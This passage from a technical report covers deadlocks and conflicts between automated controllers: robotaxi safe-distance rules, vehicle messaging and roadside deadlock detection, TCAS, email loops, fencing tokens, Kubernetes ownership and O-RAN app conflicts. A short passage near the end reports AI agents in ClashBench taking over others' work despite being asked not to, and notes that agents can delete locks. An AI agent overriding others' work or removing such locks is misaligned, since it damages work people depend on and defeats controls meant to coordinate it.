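In the last case, ranking the two features would not help, because emergency braking has finished its task and only cruise control is giving a command. The car needs a different rule, for example that cruise control may not start the car moving again after an emergency stop until the driver confirms.

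Engineers could also treat two cars as two controllers that share a junction, and ask the same questions about both. But they would have to know how each car makes decisions, and someone would have to be able to change how it does so. A company can do this for two of its own cars, but for cars from competing companies, those companies would have to cooperate.

### Rules for keeping a safe distance

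A car can also follow rules that make it safe around vehicles whose software its makers have never seen. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The paper starts from the fact that no car can rule out every accident, because a car surrounded by others cannot escape if one steers into it. RSS therefore defines what a car must do to behave responsibly. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim of RSS as rules that guarantee collision avoidance "as a mathematical theorem".

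When one car follows another, RSS requires a gap of at least

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

Here v is the follower's speed, u is the leader's speed and ρ is the follower's reaction time. The follower may accelerate at up to a during that time and must then brake at b or harder. B is the hardest braking expected of the leader. The first three terms add up to the follower's worst-case stopping distance, and the last term is the distance the leader covers. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

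Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the reaction time is half a second, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres.

If the follower were guaranteed to brake as hard as the leader, at 8 m/s², it would need only about 13 metres. The result therefore depends heavily on the designers' assumptions.

As long as the gap is large enough, the following car may accelerate or brake freely within its limits. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that when the gap becomes too small, the car must carry out a set manoeuvre within its reaction time. In this example, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more.

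*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the proof of this guarantee also requires all other road users to keep to certain constraints. If the leader hits a fallen tree and stops almost instantly, it slows down much faster than B allows, and a follower 40 metres behind may hit it.

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, lists the kinds of assumption a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard they might brake. It leaves the values to the developer, so two companies can comply with it and still make different assumptions. If another company assumes that the car ahead never brakes harder than 6 m/s², the gap in the example shrinks from 40 metres to 32. One of that company's cars could then merge 35 metres ahead of a car that requires 40, and the car behind would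 have to brake even though both had followed their own rules.

Keeping a safe distance prevents collisions, but it doesn't ensure that anyone moves. With both speeds at zero, the formula requires a gap of about 40 centimetres. Two cars can stand nose to tail at that distance forever without breaking the rule. Computer scientists distinguish safety, which means that nothing bad happens, from liveness, which means that something good eventually happens. A standoff is a failure of liveness, which the RSS proof of safety doesn't rule out.

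The same gap appears at junctions. Under RSS, right of way is given, not taken, so a car should let another through even if the other has no right to go first. This protects the car from reckless drivers, but if both cars give way, the rule doesn't determine which should go.

The Mobileye paper rejects the idea that a careful car must never affect other road users, because such a car would confuse human drivers and block traffic. This is a reason to choose rules that allow assertive driving, but such rules don't guarantee that two automated cars will get past each other.

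### Messages between cars

Two cars could avoid a standoff by sending each other their planned moves over V2X, which is direct radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, road equipment or networks. Standard J3216 from SAE International divides cooperation by radio into four classes, and *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) explains them with examples. The table applies the classes to two cars that meet at a narrow passage.

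| Class | What the cars send or receive | What it achieves at the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Status-sharing | What each car currently observes | Each car knows where the other is |
| Intent-sharing | Planned movements | Each car learns that the other plans to wait |
| Agreement-seeking | Proposals and replies | One car asks to go first and the other accepts |
| Prescriptive | Instructions from an authority, such as a road operator | The operator tells one car to go |

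Sharing intentions does not settle which car goes first. *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that the receiving car need not accept the information and that the sending car carries out its plan regardless. Sharing intentions helps when the cars have different roles, as when a car joining a motorway learns that another is about to pass. At the narrow passage, both cars might announce that they will wait, read each other's message, and both decide to go. They could then keep switching plans.

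Cars can seek agreement openly or by inference. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023) describes protocols in which a car broadcasts either several possible manoeuvres with their costs or its preferred path, and the others infer how to cooperate. The paper dates the first two influential protocols in this young field to 2015 and 2018.

In Europe, the telecommunications standards body ETSI defines the messages. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) lists separate message types for a vehicle's status, for hazards, for objects its sensors have detected, and for coordinating manoeuvres. It also points out that a message about a manoeuvre has an effect only if the receiving car's planning software uses it.

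*Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (2026) presents a protocol that follows the principles of ETSI and SAE. In outline, it works like this:

1. Each car broadcasts the path it plans to take over the next few seconds, at least once a second.
2. One car sends another a request for a particular manoeuvre.
3. The other car responds.
4. If it agrees, the first car confirms.
5. Both cars carry out the manoeuvre and broadcast their status ten times a second until it is finished.

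Every message, starting with the request, specifies both cars, the manoeuvre and its timing, so that cars don't confuse simultaneous negotiations. The confirmation makes it less likely that a car acts on an agreement the other has already dropped. Outdated information of this kind caused the AWS outage. Such a protocol still needs a rule for two cars that send each other the same request at the same moment.

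Some ordinary cars already send the simpler messages. Since around 2020, Volkswagen has sold models in Europe that broadcast their status and warn of hazards. Coordination between brands is further off. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets EU rules for fully automated vehicles, left out a common data format for vehicles from several makers travelling in a line because the format was "still subject to standardisation activities".

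No company seems to have announced that its robotaxis exchange messages with those of other companies. Cars from one company could communicate through its own servers without a public standard. The Waymo cars in Miami Beach either did not use such a link to agree on who should go first, or tried to and failed for at least 21 seconds.

### Detecting deadlock from the roadside

Equipment at a junction can detect how several cars affect each other, which is hard to judge from any one car. *COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a roadside system that monitors automated cars and takes control of any it classes as unsafe. Each car sends the roadside unit its position, speed, planned path and a processed view of its surroundings. The unit predicts collisions and stop-sign or red-light violations up to three seconds ahead. It also checks for deadlocks and for cars stopped for no reason.

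Like STCLocker, CoSafe infers from the cars' paths which car is waiting for which, and looks for a cycle in the wait-for graph. A stationary car's expected path may be only the spot where it stands, so CoSafe uses the path from just before the car stopped. It ignores cars waiting at a red light or stop sign.

To free the cars, the unit generates several possible paths for each unsafe car, discards those that would leave the road or hit other traffic, and searches for the best combination of the rest. If the paths of two cars cross, the car that would arrive first has priority. The unit stores this decision so that small measurement errors don't keep changing its instructions. For example, if one car would reach the crossing point after 2.0 seconds and the other after 2.1, a small error could reverse their calculated order a moment later. If no combination works, all the unsafe cars brake.

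Wang and colleagues tested the system in the CARLA simulator on 46 routes, each with two to eight automated cars among other traffic. They used seven driving systems, and for three of them they also tested ARGUS, an earlier safety system that watches and corrects each car separately. The table shows the total results for those three driving systems.

| Safety system | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|
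| None | 296 | 14 |
| ARGUS | 61 | 40 |
| CoSafe | 20 | 8 |

ARGUS prevented about four fifths of the collisions but nearly tripled the number of deadlocks. Wang and colleagues explain that it makes each car yield regardless of whether the other is also yielding, so both can end up waiting. A deadlock is usually less harmful than a collision, so the trade is still worthwhile if the cars would otherwise have crashed.

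In one case, with a driving system called VAD, CoSafe also reduced collisions, from 133 to 6, but increased deadlocks, from 1 to 5. Some cars were already too close together for any forward path to separate them, and the system cannot make a car reverse.

Across all seven driving systems, CoSafe reduced collisions from 371 to 30 and deadlocks from 56 to 18. Autoware, the most cautious of the seven, would have ranked first without CoSafe if only collisions were counted. It had just 2, but it also had 21 deadlocks and completed an average of 45% of its route. With CoSafe, it had 3 deadlocks and completed 82%.

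The researchers also changed parts of CoSafe, using a driving system called TCP, to find out which parts mattered.

| Version tested with TCP | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|
| No safety system | 21 | 4 |
| CoSafe without checks for deadlocks and stationary cars | 2 | 9 |
| Each unsafe car takes its own best path | 82 | 1 |
| Unsafe cars choose in order of arrival | 18 | 2 |
| Conflicting cars pause at random | 26 | 8 |
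| Complete CoSafe | 2 | 1 |

Random pauses did worse than no safety system, probably because each failed attempt can end in a crash or use up the space the cars need. Order of arrival worked much better against deadlock but did not prevent most of the collisions. The joint search did best because it checks whether the chosen paths fit together.

Most earlier simulations used the same driving system in every car. Wang and colleagues also ran a mixed test in which the cars on each route used three different systems in rotation. Without CoSafe, the mixed traffic had 51 collisions and 6 deadlocks. When all the cars used the same system, the averages across the three systems were about 59 collisions and 8 deadlocks. Mixing the systems therefore did not noticeably increase collisions or deadlocks in this test, although a difference of two deadlocks could easily be chance. With CoSafe, the mixed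 traffic had 9 collisions and 2 deadlocks.

CoSafe also worked fairly well with poor radio connections. There were 6 collisions and 3 deadlocks when its instructions to TCP cars arrived half a second late, and 3 collisions and 2 deadlocks when 30% of the instructions were lost. About one in six of its interventions was unnecessary, meaning that no violation followed within three seconds in the runs without CoSafe.

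These results come from simulation, and the system would be hard to introduce on real streets. It works only where a city has installed a roadside unit, so a unit at a busy junction would not have helped on the dead-end street in San Francisco. Companies would have to share their cars' planned paths in a common format and let the unit steer their cars. They would probably first want to know who is liable if an instruction causes a crash. An attacker who took over a unit could also misdirect several cars at once.

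### Help from remote staff

Companies already use people to free stuck cars, but these people often cannot drive the car away. Under the European Commission's definitions, a remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary car proposes, change its route or ask it to stop safely, but is not allowed to drive it. After a safety stop, the operator can ask the car to move itself to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. At that speed, the car would take about nine seconds to clear a junction 15 metres wide.

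A car that cannot continue safely should reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable standstill that makes a crash less likely. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), ISO 23793-1 requires a person to interact with the system before the car resumes its journey. If two cars block each other and both enter this state, they will stay there until someone intervenes, even if the road between them has cleared.

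A car in a deadlock may also fail to call for help, because its software classifies the wait as correctly giving way. A timer could trigger the call, but its time limit is hard to choose. In Cheng and colleagues' simulations, fewer than half of the alarms from a simple timer were for real deadlocks. A short limit would therefore send staff many unnecessary calls, while a long one would leave traffic blocked.

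Remote operators can resolve a standoff between two cars in the same fleet by choosing which one should move. If the cars belong to different companies, each company's operator can instruct only one of them. Unless the operators can talk to each other, both may wait, or both may tell their cars to go.

### What standards and regulations require

The main vehicle safety standards do not cover deadlock well. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) summarises two of them. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards from malfunctions, but two cars can wait for each other without either malfunctioning. ISO 21448 is more relevant because it covers harm from the limits of a system that works as designed. But both standards address the risk of harm, so they probably don't cover a standoff that delays traffic unless it also blocks an ambulance or leaves a car in a dangerous place.

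UL 4600 instead deals with the safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is safe. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) describes how engineers use diagrams to link each claim in such an argument to its evidence. A company could claim in its safety case that two of its cars will not block each other for more than, say, 20 seconds, and support this with tests of several copies of its software. Nothing in the published summaries of these three standards suggests that it has to.

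The UN rules come closest to a requirement. The UN forum for vehicle regulation adopted them in June 2026 as the first global rules for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of the draft concerned "unreasonable disruption" of traffic. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) mentioned this requirement in its comments on the draft, along with an appropriate reaction to priority vehicles.

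Guidance that Britain proposed in April 2026 shows how hard it is to define unreasonable disruption to traffic, even if a street blocked by two robotaxis seems a clear example. According to *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the requirement to avoid such disruption should still "allow normal interaction". For instance, a car may wait to turn across oncoming traffic even if others have to slow down. A deadlock between two automated cars can begin the same way, even though each car's wait would be acceptable on its own. The summary gives no time limit and no rule for deciding which car is causing the disruption.

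The rules do not seem to treat other automated vehicles as a special case. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the American regulator NHTSA, sorts the draft's provisions into six groups: the driving task, the user, the manufacturer's safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring after sale. None is specifically about encounters between automated vehicles. A manufacturer could test such encounters under the general requirements, but an authority would have to ask for it.

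The EU's regulation has a similar gap. It defines operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from a system's insufficiencies, from disturbances such as fog, and from foreseeable errors by people. In a deadlock, perhaps nobody has made an error, so an authority would have to classify the deadlock as an insufficiency of one of the systems. The regulation also requires attention to critical scenarios, which can result from "miscommunication", but its definition of these scenarios does not specifically mention communication between two automated cars.

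Countries will apply the UN rules in different ways. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that identical texts passed under two agreements and that a UN official expected them to take effect in January 2027. Under the older agreement, a country accepts vehicles approved by another member without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under the newer one, which does not provide for this. NHTSA explains that each member of that agreement then decides whether to adopt the rules at home.

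The United States has no unified federal framework for certifying automated driving systems, according to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026). Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards that don't explicitly address fully driverless systems, and the states govern how the vehicles operate. Federal crash reports leave out standoffs that don't involve a crash, as the incidents on public roads showed.

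California's Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect in July 2026, lets police send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. It also lets emergency services instruct companies to keep their cars out of an area, which could prevent robotaxis from crowding the scene of a fire. The notices may be of little use when two driverless cars block each other, because both may have obeyed the law.

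### How aircraft agree to move apart

Aviation solved a similar problem with the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Airliners that carry it exchange radio signals, and if two come dangerously close, their systems coordinate so that one tells its pilots to climb and the other tells its pilots to descend.

Collision-avoidance systems on two aircraft normally select compatible directions because each transmits its choice, and a system that receives a choice picks the opposite direction. If both select a climb at the same moment, the aircraft whose transponder has the higher address, a unique 24-bit number, reverses its choice. The same kind of fixed rule breaks the symmetry between identical robots.

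The rule works only if everyone follows it. In July 2002, two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller had told the first crew to descend. They followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. The TCAS instructions were compatible, but the first crew's training had not made it clear enough whether to follow TCAS or the controller.

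TCAS depends on a single technical standard and on laws that require large passenger aircraft to carry it. Road vehicles have no equivalent standard or laws. ETSI and SAE have defined messages that vehicles can use to coordinate manoeuvres, but manufacturers don't have to adopt them. In 2017 NHTSA proposed requiring all new cars to carry radios to communicate with each other, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023.

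Without a mandate, the benefit grows slowly because both cars in an encounter need the equipment. If cars meet at random and one in ten has it, both cars have it in only 1% of encounters. If half have it, the figure is only 25%. Early buyers therefore pay for a device but rarely meet another car that has one. Cars also share the road with cyclists and pedestrians, who carry no such equipment.

The need for unique addresses is a smaller obstacle. V2X radios change their identifiers regularly to protect drivers' privacy, but two cars need different numbers only while they face each other. Each could pick a random 24-bit number, and the chance of a tie would be about 1 in 17 million. If they tied, they could pick again.

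Aviation also had a stronger reason for agreement, because an airliner cannot stop in the air and two crews that both do nothing may collide. Two cars can usually avoid a collision by stopping, without communicating, and who should go first can be decided afterwards.

A single robotaxi company can already meet the conditions that made TCAS possible, because its cars run the same software and carry the same equipment. It could number its cars and break ties by number without waiting for a public standard. Two companies would need a shared message format and a rule that both had tested to do the same.

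## What engineers do about it in networked systems

Programs on the internet already have the shared message formats that two robotaxi companies lack. Engineers have written rules against some kinds of conflict into these formats, and other rules into databases and controllers, which can refuse a command. Most of the rules are simple, and each has a known gap.

### Endless replies

One of the oldest rules, from the Internet Control Message Protocol (ICMP), is that a machine must not answer an error message with another error message. Machines use ICMP to report delivery problems. Without the rule, two machines could get into an error loop like the ones between DNS servers.

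The rule appears in RFC 1122, an internet standard from 1989. O'Reilly's *When Not to Send ICMP Messages* lists the cases in which a machine must not send an ICMP error. These include when it receives another ICMP error, and when it receives a message addressed to a whole group of machines, because if 200 machines each reported the same fault, the sender would get 200 errors. According to Connected's *Internet Control Message Protocol*, which reproduces the standard, a machine must also silently discard any ICMP message of an unknown type.

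The original 1981 ICMP standard worded the rule too broadly, banning all ICMP messages about ICMP messages. Taken literally, this would forbid the reply to a "ping", the message people use to test whether a machine is reachable. *RFC Errata* (RFC Editor, 2008) points out that the original text can only have meant error messages.

Email needs its own rule because an out-of-office message is not an error. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) proposed a standard for programs that answer email automatically. The standard is meant to prevent useless replies and occasional loops, including worse ones in which one message triggers several replies and each of those triggers several more. A program marks its automatic messages with a line called "Auto-Submitted", and other programs do not automatically reply to marked messages.

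The rule works only if one program sets the mark and the other looks for it. Suppose Anna's out-of-office program follows the standard, but Ben's neither marks its messages nor checks for marks. Anna's program treats Ben's replies as ordinary mail and answers them, and Ben's answers everything, so the two keep replying to each other. The programmer Martin wrote a detector for automatic mail, ran it on about 100,000 emails, and found that reliable detection is not always easy. Many out-of-office programs therefore also answer each sender only once in several days. This limit would stop Anna's program after one reply, whatever Ben's does.

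A limit on the number of steps can stop loops that nobody foresaw. The counter in each internet packet sets such a limit, but it restarts with every reply. Email servers likewise add a line to each message they forward and reject messages with too many of these lines, but an automatic reply is a new message with none of them. To stop an exchange of replies, each program would have to include in its reply the counter from the message it received, lowered by one. With a limit of 20, the two AI agents that answered each other for nine days would have stopped after 20 messages, but so would useful conversations that need more.

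Engineers have to apply such rules separately at each layer of a network, because the lower layers deliver messages without interpreting them. When one DNS server sends another an error, the layer below treats it as ordinary data, so the ICMP rule does not apply. This is how hundreds of thousands of servers could still be vulnerable to error loops 35 years after RFC 1122. Even a separate rule for each protocol would miss loops between different protocols, such as the one between a DNS server and a TFTP server.

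### Outdated actions

A program can avoid overwriting newer data if the database checks the version at the moment of writing. Suppose a shop's database stores a price with the version number 7, and programs A and B both read it. B sends a new price on the condition that the version is still 7. The database accepts the price and raises the version to 8. When A sends its price on the same condition, the database rejects it, and A has to read the new price and decide again. The slow Enactor in the AWS outage checked only at the start.

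Version checks become wasteful when many programs try to update the same record. If ten programs try at once and one succeeds in each round, they need 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 attempts to make ten changes. A version check also cannot undo actions a program has already taken elsewhere, such as emailing a customer the old price.

Where such clashes are frequent, engineers use a lock, which lets only one program at a time work on a record. A plain lock would shut other programs out forever if its holder crashed, so engineers usually replace it with a lease, which expires unless the holder renews it. *Leases & fencing* explains that a short lease lets another program take over sooner after a crash, but the holder must renew it more often and can lose it by pausing too long. Typical leases last 5 to 30 seconds for long-running jobs and less than a second for systems that must replace a failed leader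 quickly.

A group of programs can choose a leader, the only one allowed to act, by giving a lease to one program at a time. Third Bit's *Distributed Lock Manager*, a textbook chapter, explains that services such as Apache ZooKeeper keep the record of locks on several servers, so the record survives if some of them fail. The servers decide by majority vote. With five servers, any two majorities share at least one server, so two programs cannot both win the same vote.

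The old leader may still act after losing its lease. BEE's *Distributed Locking* points out that a lease holder cannot observe from the inside that its lease has expired. A program may stall for many seconds, for example while it clears unused memory, and then continue as if no time had passed. It could check the clock before each write, but it might stall between the check and the write.

Fencing tokens solve this problem. Each new lease comes with a higher number than the last, and the program sends this number with every write. The database refuses any write whose number is lower than the highest it has received. BEE credits the idea to a 2016 article by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann. The table takes its timing from an example by Kriasoft, a software company, and applies it to a price that starts at 9 euros.

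| Time | What happens | Price without tokens | Price with tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A gets a 30-second lease with token 1, prepares to write 10 euros, and stalls | 9 | 9 |
| 30 s | A's lease expires | 9 | 9 |
| 31 s | B gets a lease with token 2 and writes 12 euros | 12 | 12 |
| 40 s | A resumes and sends its write of 10 euros | 10 | 12, because the database refuses token 1 |

The database can compare A's token only with tokens it has already received. If A resumed after B had read the price but before B wrote, the database would accept A's write, and B would then overwrite it without having seen it. B can prevent this by sending its token before it reads. In an example from Hazelcast, which makes software for sharing data between machines, each program sends its token once it has the lock.

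Tokens also show only which process got the lease last, and that process may not have the newest information. A slow Enactor with a fresh lease and an old plan would have had the highest token, so the database would have accepted the old plan. A number assigned to each plan would have been a better token in that case.

The scheme's main weakness is that every system involved has to support it. Hazelcast's *Distributed Locks are Dead; Long Live Distributed Locks!* states this requirement for any lock shared between machines. For example, a payment service that ignores tokens would carry out A's late order just as it would B's.

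### Rival controllers

None of these checks prevents conflict between two controllers that have up-to-date information but try to set different values. Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs on groups of machines, addresses this by recording which program owns each setting. LearnKube's *Server-side apply* (2026) explains that this is needed because people, deployment tools, autoscalers and built-in controllers can all change the same Kubernetes object, such as the description of a running service, and may silently overwrite each other.

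Suppose an engineer's configuration file sets a web shop to run three copies of a program, and an autoscaler raises the number to seven when traffic grows. The engineer later changes an unrelated line and reapplies the whole file, which cuts the number back to three during the busiest hour. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* describes how Kubernetes prevents this by rejecting the engineer's change, because the autoscaler now owns the number. The engineer can force the change, or remove the number from the file and leave it to the autoscaler. If two programs set the number to the same value, they share ownership of it, and neither can then change it without causing a conflict.

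The method also saves work, according to D2iQ's *Conflict Resolution*, because a program sends only the settings it is changing instead of reading, editing and resending the object until a write succeeds. A similar record on Wikipedia would have stopped FrescoBot the first time it tried to shorten Mathbot's links.

Ownership protects a setting only from programs that follow the ownership rules. support.tools' *kubernetes apply client side vs server side* notes that the usual command for applying a file uses server-side apply only if the user requests it. Another option lets a program take over settings that have a different owner. Two programs using this option will overwrite each other's changes, just as they would without ownership.

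Two controllers can also interfere with each other when each adjusts a different setting. Kubernetes has a horizontal autoscaler, which changes the number of copies of a program, and a vertical autoscaler, which changes how much processor capacity each copy reserves. The documentation for the vertical autoscaler warns users not to run both on the same measure, such as processor use.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a service needs 1.6 processor cores in total. The horizontal autoscaler chooses the number of copies so that each uses about half of what it has reserved. The vertical autoscaler sets each reservation to twice what the copy uses. Either one would settle on its own, but if they always act at the same moment, they can fail to settle, as the table shows.

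| Step | Copies | Cores reserved per copy | Cores used per copy | Share of reservation used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 87% |
| 2 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 29% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 87% |

In step 1 the copies use too much of their reservations, so the horizontal autoscaler adds copies while the other autoscaler raises the reservations. The two corrections together go too far, and both autoscalers reverse them. Real autoscalers act at different speeds, so such a regular cycle is unlikely, but they can still work against each other. It is safer for the horizontal autoscaler to respond to something other than how much of their reservations the copies use, such as the number of incoming requests.

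### Independent apps in a mobile network

Apps from different companies cause the same problem in mobile networks. The Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN) architecture lets operators combine equipment and software from several suppliers. Small control programs called xApps adjust the base stations every 10 milliseconds to one second, and slower ones called rApps do so less than once a second. The O-RAN Alliance, the industry group behind the architecture, divides conflicts between these apps into three types. The examples come from *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025).

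| Type | What the two apps do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | They change the same setting | Both change how much radio capacity a group of users gets |
| Indirect | They change different settings that affect the same result | One changes capacity and the other transmit power, and both affect download speed |
| Implicit | One app's setting influences the other's without an obvious link | One changes a cell's bandwidth, which alters the capacity that the other divides among users |

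The two Kubernetes autoscalers would be in indirect conflict under these definitions. But the boundary between the last two types is unclear. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) says the Alliance's specification does not explain the difference well, and researchers seem to draw the line in different places. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, give the example of an app that turns a radio off and so affects its transmission power. They call this indirect, although one setting influences another.

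O-RAN's controller has a conflict mitigation function for such cases. According to slides from the O-RAN Software Community, which develops open-source software for the architecture, an xApp can request guidance from this function before it acts. The slides' use case is direct conflict, the easiest type to detect because two requests name the same setting. To detect the other types, the function needs a list of which settings affect which results, but implicit conflicts are by definition the ones such a list is likely to miss. *COMIX* (2025) adds that xApps can also conflict with rApps, or with xApps on another controller that runs neighbouring base stations.

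If the operator doesn't intervene in a direct conflict, for example by setting priorities, the most recent command takes effect, so the faster app usually prevails. Brach del Prever and colleagues estimate each app's influence from how often it acts. If an energy-saving app acts every 2 seconds and a speed-maximising app every 10, the first has a weight of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/10), so its commands should be in force about 83% of the time. Timing also matters. If both apps act once a second, but one always acts 0.2 seconds after the other, the later one's commands are in force for 0.8 seconds of each second.

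The researchers tested this on an emulated network with one base station and three phones. They ran each app alone, recorded how it behaved, and used a weighted combination of the two records to predict the result of running both together. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), predictions of download speed differed from the measured results by at most 0.17, and predictions of allocated capacity by up to 0.45. Testing agents separately can therefore help predict a conflict, provided neither agent changes its decisions much in response to the other.

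The same experiment shows that a conflict over a setting may hardly affect users. When each app ran alone, the amounts of capacity they allocated differed by 0.99, almost the maximum, but download speeds differed by only 0.34. Each phone requested at most 2 megabits per second, so the conflict might affect users more on a busier network.

In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) produced conflicts on a real 5G base station with five phones. One app divided the radio capacity among three groups of users, starting with shares of 34%, 33% and 33%. Every few seconds, it took a quarter of the starting share from any group using less than half of that share, and gave five percentage points to overloaded groups while the freed capacity lasted. Another app requested a guaranteed 40% for one phone in each group. These requests could never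 all be met, because no group's share could rise above 39% and the three guarantees added up to 120%.

In 17 minutes, Sinha and colleagues' detector logged 147 of what they call direct conflicts, in which a guarantee exceeded a group's share. It also logged 49 indirect conflicts, in which the guarantees together exceeded the cell's capacity, and 11 implicit conflicts, in which a share changed repeatedly.

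The first two counts follow from the design. The second app acted 69 times, each time creating three conflicts of the first kind and one of the second. The true totals were therefore 207 and 69, but the logged counts are lower because the detector ignored repeats within 20 seconds. According to the paper, changing traffic alone could have caused the other 11. The study did not measure how any of this affected the phones' connections. The base station enforced the shares loosely, and in part of the run, groups exceeded their share in 39% of readings.

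In the same experiment, the base station rejected 11 of the 207 guarantees because the app was still using an outdated identification number for a phone that had reconnected. Each failure ended the next time the app acted.

### Runaway reactions

Other rules slow automated reactions down so that they cannot amplify each other. Suppose a database fails and 1,000 programs each try to reconnect once a second. When the database recovers, it receives 1,000 extra requests a second and may fail again. If each program instead doubles its wait after every failure, from one second to two, then four and so on, the wait reaches 64 seconds after six doublings, and the average load falls to about 16 requests a second. The programs also have to vary their waits at random, or all 1,000 would retry at the same moment.

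Random waits work better here than in the roadside experiment with CoSafe, because a failed attempt on a network leads only to one more request. A plain rate limit is less effective because it reduces the load from a loop without ending it, and it may also hold back useful traffic.

A controller can also wait before it reverses a change. Kubernetes' horizontal autoscaler adds copies of a program quickly, but by default it removes them only if traffic has required fewer for the past five minutes. A brief dip in traffic then has no effect, though some machines sit idle. The delay has to suit the traffic. If demand rises and falls every half hour, a five-minute wait only postpones each removal.

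Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, apply waiting to conflicts between apps. They simulated 13 base stations and 117 phones, with one app that asks for more transmit power to improve weak signals and another that asks for less to save energy. When both make a request, their method predicts the weakest signal half a second later. The signal should be at least −95 dBm (on this scale, numbers closer to zero mean a stronger signal). Earlier tests had shown that 95% of predictions were within 3.36 dB of the true value, which gives three cases:

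- If the prediction is −91.64 dBm or better, the signal should be strong enough even after a typical error, so both requests go through.
- If it is below −98.36 dBm, the signal will almost certainly be too weak, so the method blocks or reduces the power cut.
- In between, it waits for the next measurement, but no more than twice.

The researchers compared this with no intervention, and with a fixed rule under which the app that improves the signal always wins.

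| Policy | Data rate (Mbit/s) | Energy used (joules) | Decisions made when the signal was too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68.4 | 4,513 | 92.8% |
| Fixed priority | 76.8 | 4,426 | 78.5% |
| Wait if uncertain | 80.2 | 4,396 | 58.2% |

Wadud and colleagues report that their method intervened in 280 of 400 conflicts in one run, 30% fewer than fixed priority, which intervened in all 400. But while the method waits, it holds back the decrease in power and lets the increase through, which is also an intervention. Counting these cases, it intervened in 381 conflicts, a reduction of less than 5%.

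The better signal is also hard to explain, since the fixed rule always blocked the power cut and should have protected the signal at least as well. The researchers attribute the improvement only to the way their method manages each intervention. The results support resolving such conflicts, but they are weaker evidence that the waiting itself helped.

A circuit breaker stops a program from calling a service that keeps failing. After five failures in a row, for example, the program might stop calling the service for 30 seconds and then send a single test request. If that succeeds, it resumes normal calls. This gives an overloaded service time to recover, but it can make a partial failure worse. If one of a service's ten machines breaks, a tenth of all requests fail, and a breaker that trips at that rate also cuts off the nine machines that work. The AWS health checks removed working capacity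 in much the same way.

The last resort is a person who can switch the automation off, as AWS's engineers and the owner of CyberBot II did. But people are slow compared with programs. If two controllers reverse each other every 10 milliseconds and an engineer takes five minutes to respond, the controllers will have made 30,000 changes by then. The engineer must also know which program to stop and have the authority to stop it.

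### AI agents with different owners

Guidance for AI agents deals mostly with security. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Its stated aims are leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST asked for public comments on security by 9 March and on a concept paper about identity and authorisation by 2 April. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a main concern is how systems verify an agent's identity, limit its permissions and record its actions.

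In December 2025, the security organisation OWASP published a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications. It includes abuse of identities and privileges, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures, in which a fault spreads from one agent to others. The entry on cascading failures is the closest to conflict between bots, and its remedies include quotas and circuit breakers.

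These measures determine who may act, but they do not resolve conflicts between agents that are both permitted to act. Suppose assistants from two companies both try to book a shared meeting room for ten o'clock. The booking system can confirm both identities, find that both have permission, and log both requests, but it still needs a rule for who gets the room, such as first come, first served. It also needs a version check so that the second booking cannot silently replace the first.

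Current protocols leave such rules to the resource. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI models to tools and data. Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents pass tasks to each other. The 2025 versions of these protocols defined neither a general lock nor a rule for two agents that try to change the same record. Under the Model Context Protocol, the provider of a tool can label it as destructive, but the label is only a hint to the program that uses the tool.

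Hints may not be enough for AI agents. In *ClashBench*, asking agents to leave existing work alone only slightly reduced harmful takeovers. In Kanchi's experiment, by contrast, a blocking program prevented all interference. A lock that an agent can delete also depends on the agent's cooperation. A fencing token is safer because the database enforces it whatever the agent decides.

Identity controls are still useful for coordination. Kubernetes can record which program owns a setting only because each one has to identify itself, and a booking system that cannot tell two assistants apart cannot give either priority. NIST's work on identity could therefore lead to rules for coordination.

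### Who can enforce the rules

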